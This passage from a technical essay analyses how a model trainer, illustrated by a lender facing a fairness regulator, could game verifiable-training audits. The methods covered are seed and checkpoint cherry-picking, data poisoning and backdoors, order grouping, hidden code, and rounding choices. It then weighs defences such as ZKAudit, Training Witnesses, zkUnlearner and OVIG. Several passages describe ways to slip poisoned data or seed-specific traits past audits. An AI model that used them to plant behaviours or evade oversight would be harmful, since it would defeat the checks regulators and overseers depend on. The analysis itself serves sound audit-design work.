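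*WinDOM* uses GRPO, which has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above their average. Five other papers repeat GRPO or similar training with different seeds. Three do so on mathematics (*The Illusion of Diversity*, 2026; *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, 2025; and *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, 2026), one on programming (*Correctness vs Efficiency*, 2026), and one on logic (*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026).

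| Source | Weights and task | Seeds | Spread in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion, programming | 3 | σ below 0.5 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion, programming | 3 | σ about 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 7 billion, six mathematics tests | 3 | σ 0.44 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5 billion, six mathematics tests | 3 | σ 0.46 |
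| *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* | 3 billion, average of several tests | 5 | σ 0.72 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | 7 billion, competition mathematics | 3 | Scores from 7.6 to 8.7 |
| *WinDOM* | Small model, screen elements | 3 | Range of 0.4 to 0.9, depending on the test |
| *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* | 9 billion, consistency of answers | 2 | Difference of 1.3 to 2.8, depending on the method |

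Most of these spreads are modest, but an estimate of σ from three runs is very imprecise. If scores are normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for σ extends from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate. With five runs, it extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

Which seed is best also depends on the measure. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, the seed with the lowest single-attempt score, 7.6 percent, had the highest score with 256 attempts per problem, 47.8 percent against 43.3 and 44.4 for the others. A trainer free to choose both the seed and the measure could therefore present the same run as the worst or the best of the three. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* is an example of choosing a seed openly. Its main text states that it uses the seed with the better average consistency, and an appendix reports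 the other.

Some of the apparent difference between seeds comes from the testing. A reasoning model usually picks its words at random, so the same finished model scores differently each time it is tested. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each. The standard deviation of their scores ranged from 5 to 15 points and was largest on AIME'24 (30 problems) and AMC'23 (40 problems). Many gains that other papers had credited to reinforcement learning were within this noise. The paper recommends averaging the scores from at least ten tests.

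Averaging over repeated attempts does not remove all the sampling noise from a test score. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trained a model with GRPO three times, averaged 16 attempts per problem, and got 24.2, 24.6 and 26.5 percent on AIME'24. Each score is based on 480 attempts, so sampling noise alone can give it a standard deviation of up to 2 points. The standard deviation of the three scores is only 1.2 points, so sampling noise may explain all of the difference between them, with no effect from the training seed. This matters to a verifier because a trainer who picks the seed for the test can search for a lucky score without retraining, and each test takes much less time than a training run.

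### Equal averages, different decisions

Two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) illustrates this with two seeds that both reach 60 percent accuracy but agree on only 20 percent of the predictions. This is an extreme case, because it is the least agreement possible on a yes-or-no task. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for identical answers. κ settled at about 0.5 between models of the same size trained with different seeds. On a test with four equally likely answers, two such models would agree on about 63 percent of the questions. Many of the lender's decisions about individual customers could therefore depend on the seed, even if the overall approval rate does not.

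Group fairness varies more than accuracy does. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks with a single hidden layer on three tasks, including predicting from survey data whether someone has a high income. They compared error rates for men and women over 50 runs that varied both the initial weights and the data order, 50 that varied only the weights and 50 that varied only the data order. Overall performance hardly varied, but fairness varied a lot, almost entirely because of the data order. Runs that shared a data order had nearly the same fairness at every epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94 on the income task, compared with 0.04 for runs that shared only their initial weights. Here, unlike in the BERT experiments, a proof that enforced only the data order would remove most of the trainer's choice.

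This seems to happen because the model's treatment of small groups depends heavily on the last few minibatches it was trained on. High-earning women were the rarest group in the income data, and predictions for them changed almost twice as often as predictions for any other group.

One of Ganesh and colleagues' experiments suggests that much of this luck in fairness carries over to new data, whereas a lucky accuracy score fades. They took the randomly shuffled data orders that had produced the best and worst fairness on a validation set, then trained 1,000 other checkpoints on the final minibatches of these orders. Fairness on separate test data moved in the same direction as it had on the validation set. A lender that tried seeds until it found a good order might therefore get a model that also treats new applicants more evenly, but it would still be false to claim that the approved procedure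 normally produces such a model.

A trainer doesn't need many runs for this search. Fairness changed so much between epochs that 50 epochs of a single run offered about as wide a choice as the final models of 50 runs. This confirms that it is important to fix the number of training steps in advance. These were small networks, though, with a reported learning rate of 0.001. The learning rate for Jordan's image networks falls to zero by the end of training, which probably weakens the influence of the last minibatches.

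Van der Wal and colleagues found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, but they think these come more from small, unreliable tests than from differences between the models.

### Behaviour on unfamiliar data

Seeds can matter more on data that differs from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs. The real σ was 0.034 points on new photographs of the same kind and 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects. On the sketches, we would expect the best and worst of 50 runs to differ by more than a point.

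In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small language-model-style networks to recognize valid strings of parentheses. Every valid training string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, while every invalid one failed on both counts, so a network could fit the training data either by counting parentheses or by checking the nesting. All 270 got at least 99 percent right on familiar strings. On strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers but the wrong nesting, some networks rejected nearly all of them and others accepted nearly all.

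Li and colleagues trained networks with each combination of settings, using five seeds for initial weights and three for data order. The number of layers and the penalty on large weights most strongly influenced which rule a network learned, so not all of the spread across the 270 networks is due to seeds. Among networks with two or three layers, the seed also affected which rule the network learned. A trainer could search for a seed that produces the rule they prefer, and a test on ordinary strings would not reveal the choice.

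### When luck on the test is enough

The table shows how far the best of many runs is expected to be above the average run, in percentage points. It uses two of the measured spreads, those of Jordan's fully trained CIFAR-10 network and the 3-billion-weight Llama model in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*.

| Runs | CIFAR-10, on the test set | CIFAR-10, on new images | Llama, on the benchmarks |
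|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 2.3 |

The Llama figures come from only five seeds, so the gain from 100 runs could be anywhere from about 1 to 5 points. Five seeds are also too few to tell how much of that gain would carry over to new problems.

The second and third columns describe the same runs. A company that wants a better image classifier gains only 0.02 points from 100 runs, which isn't worth the electricity. If a contract or regulator requires a certain score on a known test set, the company gains 0.37 points, because nobody checks its score on new images. The lender is in the second situation, since its lucky score only has to hold up in the regulator's file.

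The formula e/2n shows how such luck could arise. It applies to approval rates as well as errors if decisions on different applicants vary independently between seeds and the formula's calibration assumption holds within each group. Suppose the lender's model is wrong about 20 percent of applicants, and the file contains 1,000 people from each group. Each group's approval rate then has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across seeds, and the gap between the two rates has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If the gap averages 5.6 points and the regulator allows 2, the lender needs a gap about 2.6 standard deviations below average, which roughly 1 seed in 200 would produce.

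With 10,000 people from each group, the standard deviation of the gap drops to 0.45 points. The same result is then 8 standard deviations away, and no realistic number of seeds would produce it. A larger test file, or one that the regulator draws after the lender has committed to its model, protects against this kind of luck without any control over seeds.

Neither removes real differences between seeds. If fairness depends on the last few minibatches, as in the experiments of Ganesh and colleagues, many decisions shift together. The formula then underestimates σ, and adding more applicants does not average the effect away. The same is true of behaviour outside the training distribution. In these cases the regulator needs a fair seed or a limit on attempts, even if its test is excellent.

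### Where the measurements stop

None of these experiments repeats the training of a frontier model, and none comes close to hundreds of runs of a model with even a few billion weights, because that would be too expensive. Ganesh and colleagues cite a cost of about $450,000 for one training run of a model as good as GPT-3, a language model from 2020. At that price, the 3,000 runs needed to show that at most 1 seed in 1,000 has some property would cost about $1.35 billion.

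The experiments also mostly measure averages over many test cases. None measures how often a seed produces a rare harmful trait, such as a habit of deceiving users in certain situations, and none uses real loan decisions. Even if someone examined ten large models for such a trait and found it in none, the true rate could be as high as 26 percent. At that rate, a trainer that wanted the trait might need to try only a few seeds.

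Because training a large model repeatedly is too expensive, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much its evaluation score varies among the last few checkpoints of a single run. Ganesh and colleagues found that the spread of fairness over the epochs of one run matched the spread over 200 runs. A regulator could use this method to get a rough σ for a large model, but it would miss anything that happens with only some seeds. For example, two of the ten runs with 410 million weights failed, which the last checkpoints of a healthy run at that size would not have revealed.

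## What can still be manipulated when the seed is fair?

Suppose the lender gets only one attempt. It commits to its data, code and settings, receives a single unbiased seed, and must accept the run that follows. It can no longer search for a favorable seed. But it still chose the data, code and settings, and the proof or audit may also leave it free to make some later decisions.

### Effects that the data carries

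A shuffle determines when the trainer uses each record, but not which records are in the file. Suppose a share a of the records is poison, meaning that someone selected or altered them to give the model an unwanted property. If the trainer draws a minibatch at random, its expected gradient at weights w is

E[∇L̂(w)] = (1 − a) · ∇L_clean(w) + a · ∇L_poison(w)

This formula does not include the seed. Sampling the data in a different order changes the noise around the average, but the average effect of the poisoned data stays the same.

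In logistic regression, for example, a record x with outcome y contributes (f(w·x) − y)x to the gradient, where f(w·x) is the model's prediction. If the lender changes y from 1 (repaid) to 0 (defaulted), this contribution increases by exactly x, whatever the current weights. Relabelling a hundred loans therefore adds the same vector to the gradient sum in every epoch and under every seed. Including a record three times triples its contribution, and omitting the record removes it. Filters can have the same effect less conspicuously because they can look like ordinary data cleaning. If one group's applications are incomplete more often, a rule that drops incomplete applications removes a larger share of that group's records.

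Jordan trained a linear model repeatedly, and the seed made almost no difference to it. A lender with such a model has far more to gain from choosing its data than from choosing its seed.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit does not protect against data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data itself. Inspecting a sample of the data may not help much either. *Training Witnesses* cites Souly and colleagues, who found in 2025 that the number of samples needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. If so, the poisoned samples make up a smaller share of a larger training set. If 100 of a million records are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 records contains none of them about 90 percent of the time.

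### Poison for one seed and poison for any seed

A trainer that knows the seed before it chooses its data can do much more, because it knows the initial weights and which record comes first. In logistic regression with one record per step and weights that start at zero, the first prediction is ½, so a record x = 2v/η with outcome 1 moves the weights by exactly v. The trainer then knows the new weights and can craft the second record for them, and so on through the whole run. Deep networks have no such formula, but the trainer can search for suitable examples by computer. Zhang and colleagues altered images this way so that a training step at known weights had the effect they wanted.

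This is why the trainer must fix its data before anyone knows the seed. A record crafted for the first step is of little use if the shuffle puts it at step 600, because the trainer could not predict the weights at that step.

Other poisoned data works whatever the weights are. In logistic regression, f is always between 0 and 1, so a record with outcome 1 moves the weights in the direction of x, and their current values affect only how far they move. For comparison, Shumailov and colleagues used an ordinary backdoor, which is trained into a deep network with altered images and also requires no knowledge of the weights.

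An attacker who poisons the training data to produce one particular set of weights has to know the seed. A fair seed barely hinders an attacker who only wants the model to behave a certain way, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. This attacker can also test the poison beforehand on made-up seeds. If it works in 20 out of 20 such runs, the attacker can be 95 percent confident that it will fail under a fair seed at most about 14 percent of the time.

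A fair seed gives less protection against tailored data in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from a published model, so the trainer knows nearly all the initial weights whatever the seed is. If the learning rate is low and the run is short, the weights stay close to their starting values, and an example crafted for those values has roughly the intended gradient wherever the shuffle puts it.

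### Controls on the dataset

The most effective control is to take the choice of training data away from the trainer, for instance by prescribing a public dataset with a known hash. A lender that has to train on its own customers' records cannot use a public dataset. The regulator can instead prescribe a selection rule, such as every application from two given years, and compare the number of committed records with a count from an outside source such as a credit bureau.

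If the data belongs to outsiders, they can help enforce the selection. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof system for deleting data from a model. The committed dataset never changes. Each owner's records come with a committed table of bits, in which a 0 removes an entry from all gradient computations. The owner checks and signs the commitment to the table, so a trainer can't quietly drop the owner's records or add new ones. After a deletion, the system combines each new table with the previous one by a bitwise AND, so a 0 can never turn back into a 1. This protection requires outside owners who check their tables, and a malicious owner can still submit poisoned data.

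A verifier can also ask questions about the committed data. In ZKAudit, the verifier sends a function after the trainer has committed, and the trainer proves the function's output on the hidden data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested this on 1,020 photographs of flowers. Proving that no training image resembled a copyright holder's image cost $108. A regulator could ask the lender for the number of records in each group, the default rates and the number of duplicates. At the same price per record, one such proof for 50,000 records would cost about $5,300, and it would reveal only what the regulator asked about.

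Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also priced an audit that requires training twice, with different inputs or settings, at $8,456 for a film recommender. A regulator that suspects certain records could have the lender prove a second run with the same seed but without those records, then compare the fairness results of the two runs. Removing even harmless records from a deep network's training data changes the result by chance, so the difference would have to be several times the usual spread between seeds to count as evidence.

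*Training Witnesses*, a system that logs a training run as it happens, lets verifiers check whether a given text was in the training data. It records a hash of every stretch of L consecutive tokens, so verifiers can find any copied passage of at least L tokens. A trainer can evade this check by changing one token in every stretch, and the model still learns almost the same thing.

These checks apply to the data the trainer declared. A proof that covers every step rules out undeclared data, but cheaper audits may miss it. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one of the 18 segments of their GPT-2 run, increasing that segment's data by either 50 percent with web text or 5 percent with computer code. Their memorization test did not detect the addition because it can only test examples the verifier knows. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining it exposed the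 addition. The method does not catch small additions in a few segments, so Choi and colleagues do not claim that it can detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

*Training Witnesses* replays a random 1 percent of the training steps. In tests on language models, it caught nearly all additions, removals and substitutions large enough for effective poisoning, and it slowed the training of a model with 2 billion weights by at most 19 percent. Each run receives a one-time number that determines which steps the system replays, and an aborted run counts as rejected, so a trainer can't repeat a run until the checks miss its cheating. The rule about aborted runs is essential because a run with one altered step escapes detection 99 percent of the time on the first attempt, and a run with 100 altered steps escapes about 37 percent of the time. *Training Witnesses* is wrong that a cheat would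 need about 100 full training runs to succeed even without this rule, because 1 percent is the chance that the system replays a given step, not the chance that a cheating run escapes.

### Other ways to set the order

A fair shuffle decides the order of whatever units the trainer gives it. Suppose the lender again wants three particular records to fall in the last 1 percent of the data order. The chance is one in a million if the records are shuffled separately, but one in a hundred if the lender has stored them as one record.

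Larger groups give the trainer more control over the order of the data. If the trainer packs the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into 50 records of 1,000 images each, there are only 50! (about 2^214) ways to shuffle the records. The seed then determines only 214 of the roughly 700,000 bits in a full order, and the trainer determines the rest. Grouping isn't suspicious in itself, since language-model developers routinely join short documents into sequences of equal length. The verifier should therefore define the unit, such as one loan application or one document, and require the trainer to shuffle the units before packing them by a fixed rule.

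Source weights can be manipulated in a similar way. Developers often draw their data from several sources in set proportions and change the proportions during training, for example to use the best texts last. The seed then picks examples within each source, but the schedule determines when each source appears. If the lender declares its three records to be a separate source, with a weight of zero until the last 1 percent of the run, it can keep them until the end whatever the seed is. A curriculum, which moves from easy examples to hard ones, has the same weakness if the trainer decides what counts as easy. Choi and colleagues note that their public generator can produce a randomized curriculum as well as a plain shuffle. The commitment would have to include the curriculum's rules, and the verifier would have to inspect them, because a commitment fixes the schedule without ensuring that it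 is fair. Setting a minimum size for sources would prevent the lender from treating its three records as a separate source.

The scheme of Choi and colleagues cannot hash data that does not exist when training begins, which excludes reinforcement learning, online learning and methods that train several models together. A seed from a beacon removes part of this difficulty. In reinforcement learning, the model's current weights, the prompts and the random numbers used for sampling determine its attempts. If the trainer has committed to the prompts and the proof covers the sampling, the trainer cannot choose the attempts. Such a proof would have to cover a great deal of text generation as well as the training steps.

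Outside data, such as human ratings, web pages or new customers, is harder to control. Giving each stage its own beacon value, as described above, keeps the trainer from choosing data to suit a known order, but the trainer can still choose data to suit the current model. The lender could measure its fairness gap every month and admit only new records that seem likely to narrow it, which would work for almost any order of the records. To prevent this, the regulator would have to require the lender to admit all of the month's applications, or to have someone else select and commit to them without seeing the model.

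### Forging and the zkUnlearner argument

Suppose a customer withdraws her data and a lender has to retrain its model without it. Wang and colleagues consider a trainer that wants to keep the benefit of the deleted record. It retrains only on permitted records, but groups them into minibatches whose gradients imitate those of minibatches that contained the deleted record. The proof of training is correct, yet the model retains some of the record's influence.

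They define this as a game. Let D be the dataset, U the deleted records and w the current weights. The trainer wins if it finds a minibatch d̃ of permitted records and a minibatch d with at least one deleted record such that

‖∇L(w, d) − ∇L(w, d̃)‖ < ε

For ε = 0, they call this exact forgery, and for a small positive ε approximate forgery.

Their lemma counts the minibatches among which the trainer can look for d̃. With minibatches of 10 and 1,024 records, one of which is deleted, a trainer that chooses freely has 3.3 × 10^23 possible minibatches. If public randomness sets the minibatches, the trainer has only the ⌈1024/10⌉ = 103 that occur in the epoch. This count assumes one seed and one epoch, and a trainer that can choose among q seeds has q times as many.

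Wang and colleagues conclude from their theorem that public randomness greatly reduces the chance of forging. Let p be the probability that a random minibatch matches some target. If the matches are independent, the chance of at least one match among n minibatches is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and they compare this chance for the two values of n. They do not bound p for approximate forgery and leave that to future research. The table shows how much the result depends on p.

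| p | Trainer chooses the minibatches | Public randomness, one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−30 | 0.00003% | practically 0 |
| 10^−6 | practically 100% | 0.01% |
| 10^−3 | practically 100% | 10% |
| 0.05 | practically 100% | 99.5% |

The theorem's claim of a large reduction is false without a condition on p. The improvement is real when p is around one in a million, but when p is 5 percent, the trainer wins almost every epoch even with a fair seed.

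The definition of the game can make p even larger. Take any fairly drawn minibatch of b records with average gradient ḡ, and add the deleted record, whose gradient is g_u. The average changes by

(g_u − ḡ) / (b + 1)

The target may have any size, so the enlarged minibatch is valid. Once ε exceeds the length of this vector, every honest minibatch counts as a win in the game and p equals 1. For minibatches of 10, this happens when ε exceeds one eleventh of the distance between g_u and ḡ.

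In another respect, the theorem understates the protection, because one match per epoch preserves little of a record's influence. To imitate an entire epoch, a forger needs a match at every step. If p is 5 percent and matches are independent, the chance of matching at all 103 steps is about 10^−134. A more useful theorem would bound how much of the deleted record's influence can survive over the whole run.

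Exact forgery is better understood. According to Wang and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues showed in 2023 that it is infeasible under certain conditions even if the trainer controls all the randomness, and gave a quick test based on a system of equations. Linear algebra shows why such conditions can exist. If two different minibatches of the same size have the same average gradient, their gradients also have the same sum. This can't happen if the gradients of all the examples are linearly independent, which is possible when a network has more weights than there are examples. Linear independence is impossible for a logistic regression with 1,024 features and 262,144 records, so this argument doesn't rule out exact forgery there, though that doesn't mean forgery is easy.

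Public randomness does not stop a trainer from using near-duplicates of a deleted record. If a couple filed two almost identical applications and only one partner withdraws, every fairly sampled epoch still uses the other application, which has nearly the same gradient. Wang and colleagues therefore have the trainer prove, for each record in a minibatch, whether its gradient lies within a set distance of the deleted record's gradient. Proving this took 0.62 seconds for 50 records in a linear model with four features. They leave open what to do about records within that distance. Deleting the second application would remove data that its owner wants to keep, and malicious owners could use the rule to get other people's records deleted.

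The randomness in *zkUnlearner* also needs strengthening, because it comes from a verifiable random function with the trainer's own key, and the trainer may generate it long before a deletion. The verifier would have to add a fresh value, as in Lee and colleagues' dropout scheme, after the trainer has fixed its key and data. The formula for choosing a record also has an error. It computes r mod (|D| − 1) from a random number r, which gives one too few possible results, so at least one committed record can never enter a minibatch. A trainer could use that position for a record it wants to declare but not train on.

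### Settings and code as extra seeds

If the commitment covers the configuration, the lender can gain only by choosing one that improves its chances across seeds. It can search for one in private, just as it can search for a favourable dataset. For example, it could try fifty configurations with made-up seeds and register the one that passes most often. The regulator's estimate of the pass rate therefore has to cover every configuration and every dataset it would accept. The regulator can make this manageable by prescribing one configuration or a short list of them.

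The stopping point is the easiest setting for a commitment to leave open. *Training Witnesses* accepts a final model if it matches any checkpoint the trainer chose to release during the run. A lender could release a checkpoint after every epoch and later present the fairest, unless the verifier also requires a particular step number. Choi and colleagues mention that a trainer could also temporarily use a lower learning rate than it reports, to hide suspiciously large changes in the weights. A proof that computes every step with the committed learning rate rules this out.

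The training program itself can carry information. A program that contains a hidden dataset, or the finished weights of another model, barely needs the declared data. *Training Witnesses* addresses this by limiting the program's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does the same thing:

K(f) ≤ B

The function f turns the current weights, the optimizer's state and a minibatch into the next weights and state. Its Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No algorithm can compute K in general, so the system measures the size of the compiled program, including any constants stored in it. This size can exceed K but cannot be smaller, apart from a fixed allowance for the programming language. A small compiled program is therefore good evidence that f contains little hidden data.

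How much a limit on program size helps depends on what the trainer wants to hide. Ten million weights at 32 bits each take up 40 megabytes, so a 1-megabyte limit keeps a trainer from storing such a model in its program, unless the model compresses extremely well. But the lender needs only 8 bits to specify one of 256 configurations, and no practical limit could prevent that. One extra line of code could also multiply the error on one group's records by ten, or make training skip the records in each minibatch that the model gets most wrong. Such a line could go unnoticed because the verifier in *Training Witnesses* does not have to see f, only a hash of it. A regulator would have to read the program or prescribe a public one. ZKAudit at least makes the architecture public, which helps a suspicious verifier, although Waiwitlikhit and colleagues count this as a limitation because trainers may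 want to keep the architecture secret.

The size limit does not cover the initial weights or the seeds either. *Training Witnesses* treats random seeds as part of the optimizer's state or the input data, and lets the trainer supply them. To support fine-tuning, it makes no claim about the initial weights, and it assumes that a verifier who inspected them would notice any large amount of hidden information. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues give reason to doubt that inspection is enough. For training from scratch, the verifier should instead compute the initial weights from the fair seed.

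The guarantees also assume that the trainer can't tamper with the logging program, which runs on the trainer's own computer. *Training Witnesses* calls this an engineering assumption for the practical version. A zkVM proof could replace the assumption but would require much more computation.

### Choices hidden in rounding

Two types of graphics processor can produce different models from the same data, settings and seed because they round differently. A verifier whose hardware differs from the trainer's must either tolerate small differences or reproduce the trainer's rounding exactly.

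*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which an auditor reproduces the training run exactly. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most differences between processors. Sometimes a value is so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one processor rounds up and another rounds down. The trainer therefore logs its rounding directions, and the auditor follows the log in these cases. Both store hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they compare branches until they find the first checkpoint that differs.

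The method gave identical models on three types of processor, for both a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and a fine-tuned GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. The compressed log for the ResNet-50 is about 96 megabytes per step, or about 7.5 terabytes over the run's 78,200 steps.

Srivastava and colleagues point out that a dishonest trainer who knows the auditor's processor can also use the log to pick from 2^n models if n values lie close to a midpoint. They consider the danger limited for three reasons. First, the trainer can't insert an arbitrary backdoor, because it still has to use the agreed data and settings. Second, the auditor needs very few corrections, about 25 per step for the ResNet-50. Third, changing the processor affected the model much less than changing the data order did, so a client who would accept any random order should accept any of these models too.

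These reasons do not hold against the lender. Twenty-five corrections per step add up to about 2 million over the run, and eight independent two-way choices are enough to give 256 models. The third reason applies only when each model is judged separately. A regulator may well accept the model from any random order but still object if the lender picks the best of 200. Rounding differences may also matter more in other runs, since Jordan found that changing one bit in the initial weights can have as much effect as a new seed.

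Srivastava and colleagues' correction rule also doesn't require the auditor to check that the value it computed is near a rounding midpoint before following the log. Without this check, a trainer could reverse far more than 25 roundings per step. The auditor should reject any log entry that reverses the rounding of a value that isn't near a midpoint.

Coarser rounding is a more thorough solution. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded to 27 bits instead of 32, the auditor needed no corrections for either model. Even rounding to 26 bits did not change accuracy, but training took longer. Without corrections, the auditor doesn't need the log, so the trainer loses the choice.

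*OVIG* instead tolerates small differences. An auditing committee replays parts of the run from committed checkpoints and compares the resulting gradients with the trainer's. *OVIG* sets the limits on these differences beforehand, using honest runs on different processors. Under fixed training settings, the check rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of honest intervals, and the whole system added 14.3 percent to the computation. *OVIG* also withstood an attacker that knew the limits, stayed within them and tried to change selected predictions.

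*OVIG* is not designed to detect every deviation, and a tiny deviation is enough for a lender that wants another draw. After learning the seed, the lender could change one number in the first step by less than the tolerance, then train as usual. In a deep network, this may lead to a different model, much as a new seed would. The committee would find nothing wrong, because it starts each replay from the trainer's own checkpoint, so differences do not build up from one replay to the next. *OVIG* reports no test of this attack. If it works, a verifier that tolerates small differences cannot limit the lender to one attempt, even with a perfect beacon and a strict register.

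Exact proofs avoid the problem by making the rounding part of the statement. ZKAudit works with whole numbers, and its accuracy on three image datasets was within 0.7 points of ordinary training. To round a/c to the nearest whole number b, the proof requires

2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

Only one b satisfies this, so the trainer has no choice as long as the proof enforces the limits on r exactly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe the upper limit as a check that 2c − r is not negative, which also allows r = 2c. For 7/2, the left side is 16 and 2c is 4, so the trainer could prove either b = 4 with r = 0 or b = 3 with r = 4. If the software follows this description literally, the trainer can choose whether to round up or down whenever a value lies exactly halfway. At the precision they used for images, that would happen in roughly one division out of 33,000, and a training step contains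 millions of divisions. Requiring 2c − r − 1 not to be negative would rule out r = 2c and remove the choice.
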